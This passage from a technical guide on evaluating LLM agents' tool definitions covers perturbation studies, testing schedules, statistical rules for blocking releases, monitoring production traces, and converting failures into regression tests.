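These results are reassuring only for changes that preserve the tool's meaning. The researchers designed the changes themselves, and they scored the model's calls but not how it interpreted what the tools returned.

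*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) included changes that made the tool definition false. It tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks of long professional and software jobs. Each test altered the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool definitions. The paper's breakdown of tool changes covers 67 tests of one model, Hunyuan-3-High. The last column converts the paper's percentages into tasks.

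| Change | Tests | Drop in success (points) | Net tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description replaced with a false one | 19 | 21.1 | 4 |
| List of allowed values changed | 6 | 16.7 | 1 |
| Nonexistent tool added | 23 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Tool removed | 19 | 5.3 | 1 |

Xu and colleagues call the false description the most damaging change, but the evidence is weak because the comparison is four lost tasks against one, with a single run of each. Their explanation is still plausible. In one edit, the description stated that a file-reading tool worked only with certain file types. The tool still ran normally, so no error message would show that the description was wrong. In the drift study, by contrast, the schema still listed the correct parameter names, so the model could detect that an old example was out of date.

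### A testing schedule

Running every test after every small edit would be slow and expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that 50 tasks with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 per run. Short billing questions cost far less, but it still makes sense to run a small set of tests often and the full set after edits that could have changed more.

| When | What to run |
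|---|---|
| After every edit to a tool definition | A small fixed set for that tool and similar ones, with a few control tasks |
| Before releasing an edited definition | Held-out tasks for the tool, plus tasks for the rest of the catalogue |
| After a change of model, reasoning setting, system prompt or harness | The full set, with repeats |
| After adding, removing or merging tools | The full set with repeats, plus new tasks that separate similar tools |
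| Every week, even with no known change | The small set, plus fixed calls to outside tools |

The small set might have 20 tasks, so it will reveal only large faults. It should stay the same from one edit to the next to keep results comparable. Anthropic also recommends running tests both on a schedule and after changes to an agent's configuration.

For outside tools, a program can save the definitions each day and report any differences. This won't catch a change in a tool's code if its definition stays the same. In one case from *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, an older version of a database server let a call change the database in read-only mode, while a newer version rejected the same call. To detect such differences, a developer can run a fixed set of calls with known results on a test account.

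When developers switch models, it helps to change nothing else at first. If they rewrite the tool descriptions at the same time, a lower score could come from either the model or the new text. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* tells developers, "Do not perform a blind model-string replacement", and recommends preserving existing behaviour and making the smallest safe change.

### When to block a release

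A rule that blocks a release after any drop in the score would block many harmless changes. Bhardwaj therefore allows three verdicts. A version passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the required rate, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. For example, if the required rate is 85%, 45 successes in 50 runs is inconclusive because the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. At the same 90% success rate, the version would need about 200 runs to pass.

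Bhardwaj blocks a release only if the drop in score from the current version is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum set in advance. The rule below applies this idea to each tool, with a minimum drop of five points. The developer estimates the noise by comparing repeated runs of the current version.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Any run deletes, sends or pays without authorisation | Block |
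| The score falls by at least five points, more than noise can explain | Block |
| The score falls by at least five points, but noise could explain it | Run more tests |
| The score falls by less than five points, or rises | Release if the test could have detected a five-point drop; otherwise run more |

Testing many tools raises the risk of a false alarm. If 20 unchanged tools each have a 5% chance of appearing significantly worse, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest *p*-value to be at most 0.05/20, the next smallest at most 0.05/19, and so on.

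*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) requires tasks that test safety rules to pass every time in three to five runs. This is a sensible minimum, but a few passes in a row are weak evidence, so dangerous tools still need limits in the code. The same requirement would be too strict for ordinary tasks. A model with a 99% chance of passing each run would have only a 13% chance of passing all five runs of 40 tasks.

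Developers can release a new version to a few users first, even if it passes the tests. Anthropic now plans to gradually roll out changes that might make its coding agent less capable, and to run a broad set of tests on each model for every system prompt change.

### Monitoring live traces

Real users ask questions that nobody thought to test. But production traces don't come with correct answers, so a developer has to look for signs of trouble, and different signs reveal different failures.

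| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate for each tool and input | Malformed IDs, renamed parameters, unclear formats | A valid value with the wrong meaning |
| Repeated calls | Results that look incomplete, unhelpful error messages | A wrong answer after one call |
| How often the model uses each tool | Skipped calls, confusion with a similar tool, missing permissions | Wrong values and misread results |
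| Corrections by users | Misunderstood questions, unwanted actions | Mistakes the user can't see |
| Random review against the source data | Misread units, wrong dates, invented or incomplete results | Rare mistakes |

A change in one of these figures is usually more informative than its level. If use of `list_payments` halves on the day a developer edits the description of `list_invoices`, the new description may be leading the model to call `list_invoices` for payment questions. A tool may go unused because nobody needed it, so the developer should look for requests where the model ought to have called it.

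A user's correction can reveal a gap in the tests. "No, I meant invoices we sent in October" suggests that the model filtered by due date. But Anthropic notes that feedback is sparse, tends to concern severe problems and rarely explains what went wrong. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems.

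None of the automatic signals would reliably catch the $125,000 answer. In SPRING-5, about half of the wrong answers were silent failures like this one, so a reviewer who reads only traces with errors or complaints could miss them. Reviewers should also read a random sample of runs that appeared to succeed, including runs with no tool call.

The reviewer has to work out the answer from the billing records, because the trace alone looks consistent. Searching for expressions of doubt won't help much. Xu and colleagues read 30 failed runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, covering several kinds of altered input, and in 27 of them the model never said that anything might be wrong.

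Anthropic recommends reading a sample of traces every week. If 2% of apparently successful answers are wrong, a random sample of 100 of them has an 87% chance of including at least one wrong answer. If the reviewer finds none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. It's worth reading extra traces in which the model uses tools that send messages or make payments, but the developer should estimate the overall error rate from the random sample alone.

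### Turning a production failure into a test

Suppose a reviewer finds that the agent gave a customer's September billing as $2,300 when the correct figure was $1,900. The developer can turn this into a test in six steps:

1. Save the trace, the tool definitions, the system prompt, the model version and the relevant records as they were at the time.
2. Work out the correct answer from the records and find the first mistake in the trace.
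3. Run the request several times with the same setup. If the failure occurs in 10% of runs, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it again.
4. Replace the customer's data with invented records that preserve the cause, such as an invoice issued in August and due in September. Check that the failure still occurs.
5. Write a few related requests with different customers, months and wording, and hold some of them out.
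6. Make the repair, then run the new tasks and the usual tests for the rest of the catalogue.

Even if the failure doesn't recur in step 3, the developer should keep the case, because the failure may depend on an earlier message or on data that has since changed. Anthropic recommends that the team responsible for an incident write a test for it and keep it as a permanent regression test, which checks that an old problem hasn't returned.

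### Retiring tasks that have become easy

A task that every model passes can't show whether a new description is better, but it can still show that something has broken. Anthropic therefore separates capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which should have a pass rate near 100%. When models consistently pass a capability task, it can "graduate" to the regression set.

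*Agentic Behavior Engineering* goes further and says that developers should never remove regression cases. That helps catch old faults if they return, but makes each round of testing more expensive. A reasonable compromise is to run the oldest and easiest tasks only before major releases. A developer can delete a task when the tool or rule it tests no longer exists, or when another task tests the same thing.

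Before moving a task, the developer should try it on the cheapest model they might use. Four SPRING-5 tools misled the weaker GPT-5.6 model but not the stronger one, so a task that looks useless with one model may be useful with another.

A falling failure rate on an old set is weak evidence that the agent has improved in everyday use. Developers have usually repaired the tools with those tasks in mind, and a newer model may guess facts that the descriptions still omit. If the tasks are public, the model may also have seen them in training. To check, the developer can collect new requests from real use and run both versions on them. Here is an invented example:

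| Version | Failures on old tasks (%) | Failures on new requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's | 20 | 15 |
| Current | 4 | 14 |

Judged by the old set, the current version removed four-fifths of the failures, but users would notice almost no difference. If the provider has withdrawn last year's model, the developer can't fill in the first row for the new requests. The gap between 4% and 14% would still be a warning that the old set no longer represents what users ask.

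The developer can also remove the repaired sentences from the descriptions and run the old tasks again. If the model still passes, those tasks no longer test whether the descriptions contain the necessary facts. For `list_invoices`, the model might pass because it has learned to treat unlabelled amounts as cents. It could then mistake dollars for cents when using a tool that returns dollars, so the new tasks should include such a tool.
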